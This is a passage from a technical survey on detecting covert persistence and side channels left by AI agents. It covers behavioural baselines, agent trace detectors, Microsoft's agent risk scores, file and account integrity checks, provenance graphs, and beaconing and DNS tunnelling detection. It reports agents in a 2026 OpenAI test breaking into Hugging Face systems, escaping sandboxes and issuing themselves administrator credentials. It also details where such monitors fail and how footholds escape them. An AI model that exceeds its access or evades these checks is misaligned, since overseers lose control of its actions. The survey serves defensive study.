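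The scores above treat a session as a set of totals and ignore order. A sequence model learns which event usually follows which, and scores each event by how improbable it was:

surprise = −log₂ P(next event | previous events)

An event with probability one half scores 1, and one with probability one in a thousand scores about 10. Creating an account right after reading a web page may be surprising even if the agent often does both. Canale's version used only the two preceding events, so it ignored timing. A foothold that an agent installs in the ordinary order also gets an ordinary score. Agents reach the same result by different routes from one run to the next, which makes harmless sequences look improbable too.

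Each of these methods needs a cut-off. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, lets the user set it, because a lower cut-off finds more anomalies but also produces more false alarms. The methods also use only the features someone has chosen to measure. If those features include the number of files written but nothing about their contents, writing a login key counts the same as writing a log file.

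### Combining many weak signals

Organisations run dozens of detectors and have to merge their output into one list for analysts to read from the top. Adding the scores together is the obvious method, and Canale found it to be the worst. The alternative he tested treats each signal's weight w roughly as the chance that something is wrong, and raises the risk r of the account concerned by

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

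Three signals of weight 0.4 give a combined risk of 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78, although none is convincing alone. The best version also discounted signals that fire often, dividing each signal's strength by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times its rule fires per day. A signal of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and 0.2 if it fires 30 times.

With a limit of ten false positives a day for the whole company, an isolation forest alone found 3 percent of attacks, the sequence model 4 percent and the behaviour baselines 7 percent. The sum of all the signals found 2 percent, the formula above 10 percent, and the version with the heavy discount 49 percent. Other designs don't decide a case on a single score alone. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* escalates a case only when it has several types of evidence as well as a high total. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection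 with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an automated investigator that uses unusual behaviour only to strengthen or weaken conclusions drawn from other evidence.

One drawback of the merging step for detecting covert persistence is that risk has to fade, or old signals pile up. When Canale raised the half-life of risk from 1 hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. He settled on six hours. In the earlier example, an agent creates an administrator account that someone uses nine days later. By then, the risk from the account's creation would have halved 36 times, leaving almost nothing. To connect the two events, a detector has to keep a record of the account itself.

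The other drawback is that a program being new to a company is a useful signal only when new programs are rare there. In the simulation, the combined score detected 70 percent of attacks that used new malicious programs, but only 5 percent once staff installed 300 harmless new programs a day. Coding agents routinely write and run new scripts, so new programs may already be that common at a company that uses many agents.

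### What breaks when the subject is an AI agent

A new version of a model has no history. Ten sessions are enough for a rough average, but a standard deviation estimated from ten sessions is typically off by about a quarter, and every z-score is off with it. A common statistical remedy is to start from the peer group and let the agent's own record gradually take over:

μ = (n × own average + k × peer average) / (n + k)

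Here n is the number of sessions so far and k sets the weight of the peer average. With k = 10, a peer average of 8 and the agent's own average of 2, the baseline is 6 after five sessions and 3 after fifty. An organisation can also run the new version on old tasks before release and use those runs as its history, which nobody can do with a new employee. This works only if the model behaves the same way in those runs as it does after release.

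An agent's activity also depends heavily on its task, as the deployment example showed. Separate baselines for each kind of task and each version can account for this, but they leave less data for each baseline. An agent with 5 kinds of task and 3 versions in use needs 15 baselines. At 40 sessions a day, evenly divided, each takes about 11 days to reach 30 sessions, and the supplier may have replaced one of the versions by then. The task label must also come from the person who requested the work, because an agent that labels its own session a deployment chooses the baseline used to score it.

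When many copies of an agent run under one identity, the profile describes a mixture of their activity. Suppose half of an account's sessions are ordinary (average 2 writes, standard deviation 1) and half are deployments (average 8, standard deviation 3). The combined profile has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.7. An ordinary session with 7 writes would have a z-score of 5 against other ordinary sessions, but only 0.5 against the combined profile. Detection is harder still if the records don't separate the sessions. If 40 ordinary sessions are recorded as one total, five extra writes by one copy raise the z-score by only 0.8. Giving each agent its own identity helps, and giving each run its own session identifier helps more.

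The hardest problem is harmful behaviour that is already present while the detector learns. If a model has left a login key behind in every session since its first day, the profile records one key per session as normal, and the detector would flag the first session without one. Denning's hypothesis fails here because the violation isn't abnormal. Per-task baselines don't help, since they all include the behaviour.

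Comparing parallel runs helps if only some of the runs misbehave. An organisation can give the same task to 20 copies of an agent, each in an isolated environment, and investigate if one creates an account that the other 19 did not need. If an agent does this in 5 percent of runs, there is a 64 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs. Running 20 copies is expensive for routine work, but an organisation can afford it for a sample of important tasks. Some of the runs should use a different model in case the copies share a fault, although two models will also differ in many harmless ways.

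Analysts can also compare an agent's actions with the task it was given. An agent asked to refresh a sales report does not need a new login key, whatever it or its peers have done before. This check works from a model's first session and does not depend on a clean history. However, a reviewer, usually another language model, must read what the agent wrote and judge whether the task required it.

### Experiments on agent traces

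*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that contents matter for detection. Its main dataset covered 80 tasks and held 605 normal agent sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had tampered with the inputs or outputs of the agent's tools. Zavrak trained some detectors only on metadata, mainly the name of each tool and the length of its response. Others used a numerical representation of the text that the agent sent and received, either alone or with the metadata. Zavrak compared the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

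A neural network using only metadata had an AUROC of 0.64. With the contents of tool calls included, the same kind of network reached 0.92, and XGBoost, an older and simpler method that combines decision trees, reached 0.975. The attacks mostly changed what the agent sent to tools and what the tools returned, rather than which tools it used, so they left little trace in the metadata.

Zavrak also found an error that could affect other studies. A metadata detector scored 0.90 when the test sessions came from the same tasks as the training sessions, but only 0.64 on new tasks. It had learned which tools go with which task, and the attacked sessions happened to have a different mix of tasks from the other sessions. This supports the argument for per-task baselines, and it means that a detector may score far below its published result as soon as it is used on a new kind of task.

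These detectors learned from labelled attacks, which an organisation rarely has for its own agents. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used only normal behaviour in *TraceAegis*. They built two test agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that files purchase requests, and recorded 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Their system learns the usual order of tools, splits each trace into short units, and has a language model summarise when each unit is appropriate. For example, knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral. The system flags a new trace if the order of tools is unfamiliar, or if the order is familiar but the conditions do not fit.

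Splitting the traces mattered most. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the clinic agent's F1 score (an average of precision and detection rate) was 0.97. It fell to 0.91 without the summarised conditions and to 0.76 without the splitting. As in the deployment example, a long trace that mixes several jobs makes a poor baseline. The system also never discards a learned relationship between tools, which is worrying for persistence because a harmful routine in the training traces would count as normal indefinitely.

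Uddin and Hajira tested three of the standard methods (an isolation forest, an autoencoder and a random forest) on the same set of user interfaces, which resembled those that agents generate for people to click on. They made 3,000 harmless interfaces and altered copies of them to make 1,000 malicious ones, for example by attaching an account deletion to a button labelled "View invoice". The isolation forest found fewer than half of the malicious interfaces in the test. They attribute this to the method mainly catching extreme cases, but they also trained it on data that was one-quarter attacks, while the autoencoder learned only from harmless examples. We therefore can't tell whether the poor result came from the method or from the attacks in its baseline. The random forest, which was trained on labelled examples, gave very few false alarms but also missed most of the subtle attacks, which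 changed one or two of about twenty components.

*StepShield* (2026) tested detectors on a set of agent traces, 8.1 percent of which came from rogue agents. A language model judge did far better than pattern-matching rules, mainly because the rules also flagged most of the harmless traces.

| Detector and data | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | 96.3% | about 3% per trace |
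| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | 93.3% | about 7% per trace |
| Uddin and Hajira, isolation forest | 43.5% | about 5% per interface |
| Uddin and Hajira, autoencoder | 73.5% | 6.5% per interface |
| Uddin and Hajira, random forest with labels | 74.0% | 0.5% per interface |
| Zavrak, XGBoost with labels, main dataset | 92.7% | 7.1% per session |
| Zavrak, XGBoost with labels, second dataset | 64.3% | 27.4% per session |
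| *StepShield*, language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% per trace |
| *StepShield*, pattern rules | 86% | 78% per trace |

(The figures for Liu and colleagues are with DeepSeek-V3. The false positive rates marked "about" follow from the precision, detection rate and accuracy in the papers.)

Most of the false positive rates lie between 3 and 8 percent, which would mean hundreds of false alarms a day at a company with a few hundred busy agents. The conditions also favoured the detectors. The data came from test environments, and in Zavrak's main dataset all the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so a detector could score well partly by recognising that model's style. On Zavrak's second dataset, which had shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost missed a third of the attacks and flagged more than a quarter of the harmless sessions.

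Some footholds resemble the attacks that these detectors missed most often. Zavrak's neural network detected 37 percent of the 57 attacks that changed only what the agent sent to a tool, compared with 87 percent of those that also changed the tool's response. Adding a role to an account or a line to a startup file may likewise change only one argument in an otherwise normal session.

These experiments tested whether a detector could recognise a bad session or interface. None measured persistence by following a foothold from the session that created it to a later one that used it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found the same gap in 116 papers published up to April 2026, none of which offered a benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

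### Microsoft's risk scores for agents

Microsoft already sells baselining for agents through its identity service, Entra, which learns each agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky when that activity changes. Of the six detections listed in Microsoft's documentation, only two compare an agent with its own past: access to resources it does not usually use, and more sign-ins than usual. The other four are failed attempts to access forbidden resources, sign-ins on behalf of a user already under suspicion, matches with known attack patterns, and an administrator's finding that the agent is compromised. Entra uses these detections to assign a low, medium or high risk level, and a standard Microsoft policy blocks agents at the high level.

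All six run offline, after the event, and mostly concern sign-ins and access. An agent that used its normal login and permissions to write a key into a file would trigger none of them, unless the file were in a location the agent had never accessed. Administrators can also mark an alarm as safe, which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. This reduces false alarms, but marking a real foothold as safe by mistake makes the next one of the same kind harder to find.

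On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced a broader score, Dynamic Agent Risk, alongside other new controls for agents (Abdo, 2026, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*). *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Microsoft updates the score continuously from its identity, device, cloud and network tools, and that the score rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent may first lose write access but keep read access. Its more consequential actions may then need a person's approval, and at the highest scores the system isolates or stops the agent. A change in the score also prompts other AI agents to investigate the agent, and they can contain it themselves.

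This comes much closer than the sign-in detections to comparing actions with the stated task, and device records could show a new scheduled job or key file. Riley does not report how Microsoft works out what the user intended, which is the difficult part. Automatic responses also make false alarms more harmful. An agent that loses write access halfway through a deployment may leave a server half configured, whereas a false alarm on an analyst's list wastes only the analyst's time.

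Microsoft has extended Purview, its insider risk product for employees, to agents. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) describes a policy that applies automatically to agents on two of the company's agent-building platforms. The policy raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds, and customers can adjust or delete it. After several postponements, Microsoft (2026) scheduled general release for mid-June to the end of July 2026. Microsoft's *Insider risk management for agents* describes indicators and a risk score built specifically for agents, but according to its *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, administrators add an agent to a policy the same way they would add a user.

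Some of the product's methods for employees have no obvious counterpart for agents. Microsoft gives the example of a policy on data theft by departing staff, which does not apply to a user until the personnel system reports a termination date. An agent has no such date unless somebody sets one, such as the end of its project.

Microsoft's documentation for these products and Riley's account of the new score include no detection rates or false positive rates, and no vendor appears to have published either for an agent risk score. The closest available evidence is a test of TraceAegis by Liu and colleagues, several of whom work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. A technology company's internal attack team tampered with a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages, and TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94 percent. Liu and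 colleagues don't report a matching false positive rate, and an agent with five fixed stages is far easier to baseline than one that takes whatever work it is given.

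## Detecting configuration changes

A baseline detector has to catch an agent while it is misbehaving, but an analyst can look for the configuration changes it made at any time until someone undoes them. The administrator account in the earlier example went unused for nine days, but it would have appeared in a daily list of accounts on every one of them.

What an agent can reach or influence after its task depends on the state of its environment at that point, including which accounts exist, which keys they accept, which jobs will run and which text later agents will read. If this state were the same as before the task, the agent would have no more access than it had then. An agent that has gained lasting access must therefore have changed something, and the change must last as long as the access does. But this state is large and includes things that no organisation records, so the value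 of checking for changes depends on how much of it an organisation can list, compare and explain.

### Tripwire and file integrity monitoring

*The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes a free program for Unix machines, released in November 1992. Kim and Spafford wrote the program after a series of break-ins in which administrators had trouble finding all the "backdoors" that intruders had left. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) reports that thousands of sites were using it by February 1994. *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire*, also by Kim and Spafford, opens with an administrator who discovers that somebody logged in with full rights at 3 am and deleted the audit files before leaving. She can still examine the remaining files on the machine.

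Tripwire starts from a machine the administrator trusts. The administrator chooses which files and directories to watch, and the program computes a signature (now usually called a hash) for each file, which is a short fixed-length number that depends on the file's whole contents. It stores the signatures in a database along with details such as each file's owner. The administrator puts the database somewhere an intruder cannot alter it, ideally on read-only media. Regularly, such as once a day, the program recomputes the signatures and reports every added, deleted or changed file.

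Some earlier checkers recorded only properties such as a file's length, owner and time of last change. An intruder with full rights could alter the contents and leave these properties as they were. An n-bit signature of the contents is harder to forge, because reproducing it by making random adjustments to the file takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts. On a common workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford could forge a 16-bit signature for the Unix login program in 0.42 seconds and a 32-bit one in four hours. For a 128-bit signature, they ran 130 workstations for several weeks, generated 17 million signatures and found no match. Current tools commonly use 256-bit signatures.

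A signature shows that a file has changed but not what changed or whether it matters. Logs, documents and source code change constantly, and Kim and Spafford warned that long reports of harmless changes would bury the important ones. They preferred choosing carefully what to watch to filtering the report afterwards. When an administrator decides that a change was harmless, they need to update the database so that it does not appear in the next report. Updating is awkward if the database is on read-only media, especially when legitimate changes are frequent.

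### From files to accounts, keys and jobs

The same comparison works for anything an organisation can list. An inventory of accounts might record each account's name, role and accepted keys. Comparing today's inventory with yesterday's shows which accounts are new, missing or changed. This comparison is more informative than a signature of the accounts file, because it can show that the change was a new administrator called "report-sync". It also covers accounts at a cloud provider, which aren't stored in files on the organisation's machines. Organisations can make similar inventories of permissions, scheduled jobs, services and plugins.

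The inventory should also include agents' own settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Mini Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread through about 323 software packages in May 2026. It added start-up instructions to the settings files of a coding agent and a code editor, so that it ran again whenever a developer opened the project. Both were ordinary text files in known places, so a Tripwire-style check could have found the changes. But the check has to happen before the agent starts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a flaw that let a malicious project run commands while a coding agent was starting up, before the user was asked whether to trust the project.

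Comparing a system with an earlier snapshot misses any unauthorised change that was already there when someone took the snapshot. Administrators can instead compare the system with a declared desired state, which is a written description of what should exist. With Hobgoblin, a tool that predates Tripwire, administrators wrote a template and the program reported files that did not match it. Many organisations now keep such descriptions for their servers and cloud accounts, and use software that creates whatever the description lists. Unlike comparison with a baseline, comparison with such a description also exposes a login key that a model has left behind in every session since its first day.

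The description then becomes a target itself. An agent that can edit the description can add an account for itself, and the software will create the account and restore it whenever someone deletes it.

### Matching changes to approvals

An inventory comparison lists harmless and harmful changes together. Reconciliation means matching each change to an approved task and investigating the remainder. Suppose that a company's inventories show 400 changes in one day (all the numbers in this example are invented). Software updates on 60 servers account for 240 of them, scheduled key replacements for 100, and individual requests, such as read access for a new analyst, for 56. That is 396 changes, which leaves four:

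- An installer created a service account that the installation request did not mention.
- An engineer granted an emergency permission overnight and had not yet written it up.
- A new scheduled job matches a request, except that the request names the wrong server.
- An agent that was supposed to refresh a sales report created an administrator account.

An analyst can investigate all four in an hour, at 15 minutes each. The first three turn out to be harmless, and the fourth is a foothold.

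The result depends on the rule for matching changes to approved tasks. Under a loose rule, a change counts as approved if the account that made it was working on an approved task at the time. The agent was working on the sales report, so this rule would have counted its new administrator account as approved, and the analyst would never have investigated it. Agents are likely to create most of their footholds during approved tasks, so the loose rule is nearly useless for detecting them. A strict rule also checks whether the task requires that kind of change to that particular resource. Refreshing a report may require writing to the report's tables, but it doesn't require creating an account.

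Suppose the company now adopts agents, and the number of changes rises to 20,000 a day. If 99 percent still match, the 200 left over each day take 50 hours of work. To get back to four unmatched changes a day, the company would have to match 99.98 percent, and the easiest way to do that is to loosen the matching rule.

A better way is to reduce the number of changes that need matching. Files in a workspace that the company deletes after each session cannot outlast the task. If these account for 19,000 of the 20,000 changes, then 1,000 remain to be matched, and 10 are left over at the same match rate. The company can also specify for each type of task which lasting changes it may involve, and it can require each agent to submit a list of the lasting changes it made. The changes to investigate first are then

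L − (A ∪ D)

where L is the set of lasting changes found in the telemetry, A is the set of approved changes and D is the set that the agent disclosed. If the disclosures are accurate, this set contains the changes that are neither approved nor disclosed, as the definition of covert persistence requires. An agent cannot shorten the set by leaving an account off its list, because L comes from the telemetry. Changes that the agent disclosed but nobody approved still need attention, but the company already knows where they are.

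### Provenance graphs

Reconciliation requires knowing which session made each change. An inventory shows only that an account exists, and the log may attribute its creation to an administrator login that several agents share. A provenance graph links each change to the session that made it. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges record actions between them, such as a process starting another process, writing a file or opening a connection.

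For the administrator account, the graph might show that the agent's harness started a command shell, the shell started the system's account tool, and the tool wrote to the account file. Nine days later, a login program read that file and started a new session. An analyst can trace backwards from the account file to the agent's session, and forwards from the later login to everything the new session touched. *Are we there yet?* (2023) credits BackTracker as the first system to use such graphs for intrusion detection.

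Tracing is harder for long-running processes. If a process has read 300 files and then writes one, the graph cannot show which of the 300 influenced the result, so it connects the new file to all of them. Researchers call this dependence explosion. An agent's harness is especially prone to it because it may run for days and read hundreds of files.

Several recent designs adapt provenance records to agents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a log entry for every tool call that identifies the session, the agent's plan at the time, the call itself and the credential that allowed it. An investigator could use these entries to find which calls in a session used a particular credential after the plan changed. Ding and colleagues found almost no work on auditing which credential authorised which effect.

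*Agent-Warden* (2026) works inside the Linux kernel and follows an agent's influence from a file the agent writes to any program that later reads it. This matters for scheduled scripts, which run after the agent's process has ended. An earlier tool, AgentSight, matches an agent's communication with its model to the effects on the system, but its design does not specify this link through files. *Agent-Warden* tracks only processes and regular files, so it does not cover an account that an agent creates through a cloud provider's website.

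*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) combines an agent's configuration, actions and stored memory in one graph, and traces a suspicious event forwards into memory and other agents. Such a graph can only be as complete as the records used to build it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that the agent program OpenClaw stores tool calls with their results, scheduled jobs and sub-agent runs. For the AutoGen framework, the paper lists no recovered logs of tool calls or tasks passed between agents.

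### How well provenance-based detectors perform

Researchers also use provenance graphs to raise alarms. A detector learns what normal graphs look like and flags nodes that do not fit. Much of this work relies on recordings of staged attacks that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began publishing in 2018. Researchers have reported near-perfect results for many detectors on these recordings.

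*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) attributes part of this success to generous labelling. Some studies counted everything within two steps of an attack as malicious, and others counted everything that descended from it, so detectors got credit for flagging thousands of harmless nodes. When the researchers compared DARPA's attack reports with the data by hand, they found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per recording. *ORTHRUS*, which introduced one of the more selective detectors, attributes the industry's reluctance to adopt this technology mainly to the effort of investigating alarms.

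*Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in a common framework and concluded that they were "not viable for practical deployment". Velox, a small neural network, matched or beat the best of them on five of seven DARPA recordings. It examines one edge at a time, using only text such as file paths, command lines and network addresses, so it makes little use of the graph.

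Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tried an even simpler method in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They listed every program name and location in the training data and flagged any process not on the list. They compared this list with learned detectors, setting each detector's cut-off at the highest score that any harmless process received in a separate validation period. With those cut-offs, the list had the best F1 score on all four of their main recordings. On one of them, Theia, it found about 60 percent of the attack processes with a false positive rate of 0.24 percent per process, but only 18 percent of its alarms were correct.

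Guerra and colleagues also built a larger model, Theseus. On Theia, it had a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, and 60 percent of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was 0.25, slightly below the list's 0.27, but rose to 0.62 with a lower cut-off. The higher score shows what the model could achieve with a well-chosen cut-off, but they found that cut-off by trying several on the test data, which an organisation could not do in advance.

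A detector can have high precision and still miss most of an attack. On another recording, Cadets, 88 percent of Velox's alarms were correct, but its F1 score of 0.007 implies that it found well under 1 percent of the attack processes. One correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation, but the analyst must then find the rest of the attack, which may include the foothold.

The simple list would work poorly for agents. It would miss an agent that creates an account with the operating system's own tool, because that agent runs no unfamiliar program. It would also raise constant false alarms about a coding agent that writes and runs harmless new scripts all day.

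The evidence closest to persistence comes from *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five detectors with data from two commercial security services. Two of the attacks were staged and planted a backdoor, one on a Windows test machine and one on a Linux test machine. Two were real: a cryptocurrency miner that kept itself running with a scheduled job, and a data theft by an intruder who was inside before monitoring began. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, per process for Nodlink and per node for the others.

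| Detector | Backdoor, Windows | Backdoor, Linux | Mining attack | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 73% / 45% | 33% / 19% | 39% / 51% | 19% / 35% |
| Flash | 26% / 5% | 0.2% / 3% | 0.3% / 4% | 25% / 30% |
| Orthrus | 2% / 0.01% | 0.4% / 1% | 0.03% / under 0.01% | 0% / 0.1% |
| Kairos | 95% / 12% | 27% / 51% | 2% / 52% | 13% / 26% |
| Nodlink | 81% / 36% | 2% / 3% | 86% / 19% | 95% / 13% |

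The Linux backdoor most resembles a foothold that an agent might leave, because the attacker installed it and then connected only a few times. Magic found 33 percent of the backdoor's traces but also flagged 19 percent of the harmless nodes. Kairos found 27 percent of the traces and flagged 51 percent of the harmless nodes. The other three systems found almost none of the traces.

Nodlink did best on the real attacks, but it raised about 39,800 false alarms about the mining attack from one day of one machine's logs. Many were repeats, because each run of a program counts separately. The alarms came from only 321 distinct programs, though that is still a lot to review for one machine.

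Orthrus has the lowest detection rate in three of the four tests, but its results are arguably more useful than that suggests. It raised an average of 18 alarms about the mining attack, few enough for an analyst to investigate, and half of them were correct. Bilot and Pasquier think a practical detector should find at least one node of every attack and raise few false alarms, even if it misses most of the nodes. Orthrus was unreliable by that standard, because it missed the data theft completely, and Xiao and colleagues also report a count for the mining attack in which it found nothing.

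They then ran the detectors on a machine that was not under attack but whose harmless activity changed every day, as is likely on machines that run agents. Three of the five had false positive rates above 23 percent. Grouping similar processes and dismissing the frequent ones reduced Nodlink's false positive rate from about 25 to about 10 percent and cut the analyst's work by two-thirds. But if many copies of a model leave the same foothold, this method could dismiss it because it is frequent.

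These error rates are for detectors that score every node on a machine. Using a graph to explain a change that an inventory has already found is easier, because the analyst traces back from a known point. Few organisations can do even this. Goyal and Bates (2026), in *Lessons Learned through Customer Discovery in a Provenance-based Security Start-Up*, know of no commercial tool with full provenance tracking, though their company has an interest in saying so. Existing products usually show which process started which, but typically don't record individual reads and writes, so an analyst may be unable to connect an agent's script to the scheduled job that later runs it.

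### Where the search for lasting state fails

*An agent's foothold may be somewhere that nobody monitors.* In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents during a cybersecurity test, the agents stored credentials and attack programs in an account at another company's storage service and sent commands through a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments) controlled through public services. An inventory of any one sandbox would have revealed little about what the agents kept elsewhere. An organisation can ask an outside provider to list the accounts the organisation holds there, but it cannot list other people's accounts.

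The organisation can access an agent's memory but will find it hard to check. The memory file may change in every session, so a new signature shows only that the agent has been working. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that an agent cannot tell whether a user or an installed add-on wrote an entry in its instruction files. A harness that records the origin of every line would let a reviewer read only the lines that no user wrote. But the reviewer would still have to judge whether each line is harmless, which is the kind of judgement that looking for state was supposed to avoid.

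Some access leaves no lasting change for an inventory to detect. On 9 July, an agent in the same series of tests took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and OpenAI reports that a second agent independently did the same later that night. Until someone fixes such a flaw, a new copy of the model can exploit it again without help from the first. This isn't covert persistence under the earlier definition, because it requires no lasting change, but a clean inventory doesn't protect the organisation from it.

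*The list of approved changes may be incomplete or wrong.* An analyst cannot match changes to a vague request, such as the earlier one for a report that "stays up to date", without asking the owner. If agents can open requests in the approval system, an agent can write the missing approval for its own change. Organisations can require each approval to come from an account that no agent can use and to name the lasting changes it covers. This takes up the approver's time, and the wait slows agents down.

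*An agent may be able to alter the record.* Kim and Spafford recommended keeping the record in read-only storage, and made Tripwire self-contained so that an intruder could not subvert it by replacing a helper program. Read-only storage is impractical if agents make approved changes every few minutes. A separate machine can hold the record instead, and collect the inventories with credentials that the agents don't have. This fails if the organisation gives an agent administrator rights over everything, including that machine.

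*Someone has to review changes in time.* A daily comparison finds a new foothold after 12 hours on average, and the investigation starts only then. The agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one worker to having administrator access on several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. The delay can be far longer when people are slow to look. Agents created an unauthorised account in an internal OpenAI service on 26 June, and nobody noticed it until responders investigated an outage on 5 July.

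In interviews that Goyal and Bates describe as anecdotal, many security staff said they handle only five to ten alerts a week, often because their organisations switch off noisy rules. One analyst said that most companies have no time for active incident response. An organisation with so little time could reserve immediate alerts for a few rare and dangerous changes, such as a new administrator account. Since the intrusion, Hugging Face has arranged for serious alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

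OpenAI is also adding deceptive tripwires. Kim and Spafford described an early version, a trap file whose access time shows that someone has been snooping. Employees have no reason to open the file, so it causes few false alarms among them, but an agent that searches every file in a directory may open it innocently.

### Rebuilding and short-lived credentials

An organisation can also remove footholds without finding them by replacing each machine with a fresh copy from a trusted image after every task. This deletes everything the agent left on the machine, including changes that no inventory covers. It also leaves fewer changes to reconcile, because few can outlast the task. Similarly, credentials that expire quickly limit how long an intruder can use a copied key. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face and OpenAI both rebuilt compromised machines. Hugging Face also replaced the affected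 credentials, and OpenAI began rebuilding the affected cluster along with its database and storage.

The same incident shows how both measures can fail. OpenAI already gave each run its own isolated environment, but the runs shared a service for downloading software packages that kept files and accounts between runs. On 19 July, agents running a different model found an encrypted signing key, and the means to decrypt it, among material that earlier agents had left in the service's cache. They used the key to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Short expiry times would not have stopped them, because they could issue new credentials whenever the old ones expired. Rebuilding therefore has to include shared services, and an organisation that suspects an intrusion has to replace both its credentials and the keys that sign them.

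Agents also carry state back into a rebuilt machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that clearing an agent's conversation history or replacing its model does not remove start-up instructions, plugins or settings that synchronise from elsewhere. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored from a saved checkpoint words its requests slightly differently, so an outside service may treat them as new and let the agent use a permission it had already used up.

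Memory is the hardest thing to rebuild, because the owner wants to keep most of it. An organisation can store each version and restore the last one someone reviewed, but it then loses anything useful the agent has recorded since.

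## Detecting side channels

Comparing inventories can show what an agent has left behind, but it can miss a side channel that makes no lasting change. For example, a web request can send a password out without altering any file or account. To detect such a channel, an analyst needs records of traffic, which here includes network connections, tool calls, and reads and writes in shared storage.

One sign of an unapproved channel is a destination that hardly any other machine contacts. Connections at regular intervals suggest a program checking in for instructions. An unusual amount or direction of traffic can also be a sign, as when an agent that normally downloads web pages starts uploading. Scrambled text in a field that usually holds a name suggests encoded data. In shared storage, the analyst looks for items that one agent writes and another reads although they share no task. Some channels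 become visible only over longer periods. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who moves through several stages of communication, a pattern that an analyst may notice only by comparing time windows.

Each of these signs also has common harmless causes. A new supplier's website is a rare destination, update checks are regular, and backups are large uploads. Some web services generate random-looking names, and a shared cache is designed to let unrelated users read the same files.

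### Periodicity tests for automated call-backs

Malicious software inside a network usually has to contact its operator, because the firewall blocks connections from outside. Security staff call these contacts beacons. A foothold left by an agent could send them too.

A common test counts a machine's contacts in each hour of a week, which gives 168 numbers, t₀ to t₁₆₇. A Fourier transform then measures how strongly the counts rise and fall k times a week:

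F(k) = |Σ tₙ e^(−2πikn/168)|²

A program that makes contact every six hours does so 28 times a week, so it produces a peak at k = 28. Random traffic also produces peaks, so the test shuffles the counts many times and treats the traffic as periodic only if its highest peak exceeds the highest peak in nearly every shuffled version.

*BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) uses eight filtering steps, including a periodicity test and filters that remove legitimate call-backs such as update checks. The researchers ran it on more than 30 billion web requests from over 130,000 company devices and report that it reliably exposed malicious beacons.

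Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues (2020) later tested BAYWATCH's shuffling method on a week of domain name lookups from company devices. They added simulated call-backs, 2 to 12 hours apart, to 5 percent of the devices. Even at the strictest setting, the false positive rate was 14.4 percent, which helps explain why BAYWATCH needs its other filters. Their own system, *MORTON*, gives the F(k) values to a neural network trained on infected and clean devices. It detected 77 percent of the infected devices with a false positive rate of 1 percent per device, though its training and test call-backs came from the same simulator.

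BAYWATCH and MORTON were also run for a week at two companies with 20,000 users in total. BAYWATCH raised 365 alarms and MORTON raised 77. VirusTotal, a malware database, confirmed about a fifth of BAYWATCH's alarms and 62 percent of MORTON's as malicious. Nobody knew how many devices were infected, so their detection rates couldn't be calculated. One of BAYWATCH's false alarms was for an online trading tool that a device contacted every two minutes.

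Harmless regular traffic is very common. In *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a timing test ruled out about 97 percent of the more than 500,000 destinations that university networks contacted, but this still left more than 15,000 periodic destinations a day. A second model ranked these using evidence such as each destination's history, and sent about ten a day to analysts.

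### Classifiers for data in domain name lookups

Networks that block unknown websites often still let machines look up domain names, and a lookup can carry data. The sender encodes the data as text and puts it in front of a domain the receiver controls, where "www" often goes. The local name server forwards the lookup to that domain's own server, where the receiver decodes the text and can put instructions in the reply. In *Domainator*, Petrov, Ruffing and colleagues (2025) recorded the names looked up by seven malicious programs and tunnelling tools that work this way, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2 percent of harmless traffic.

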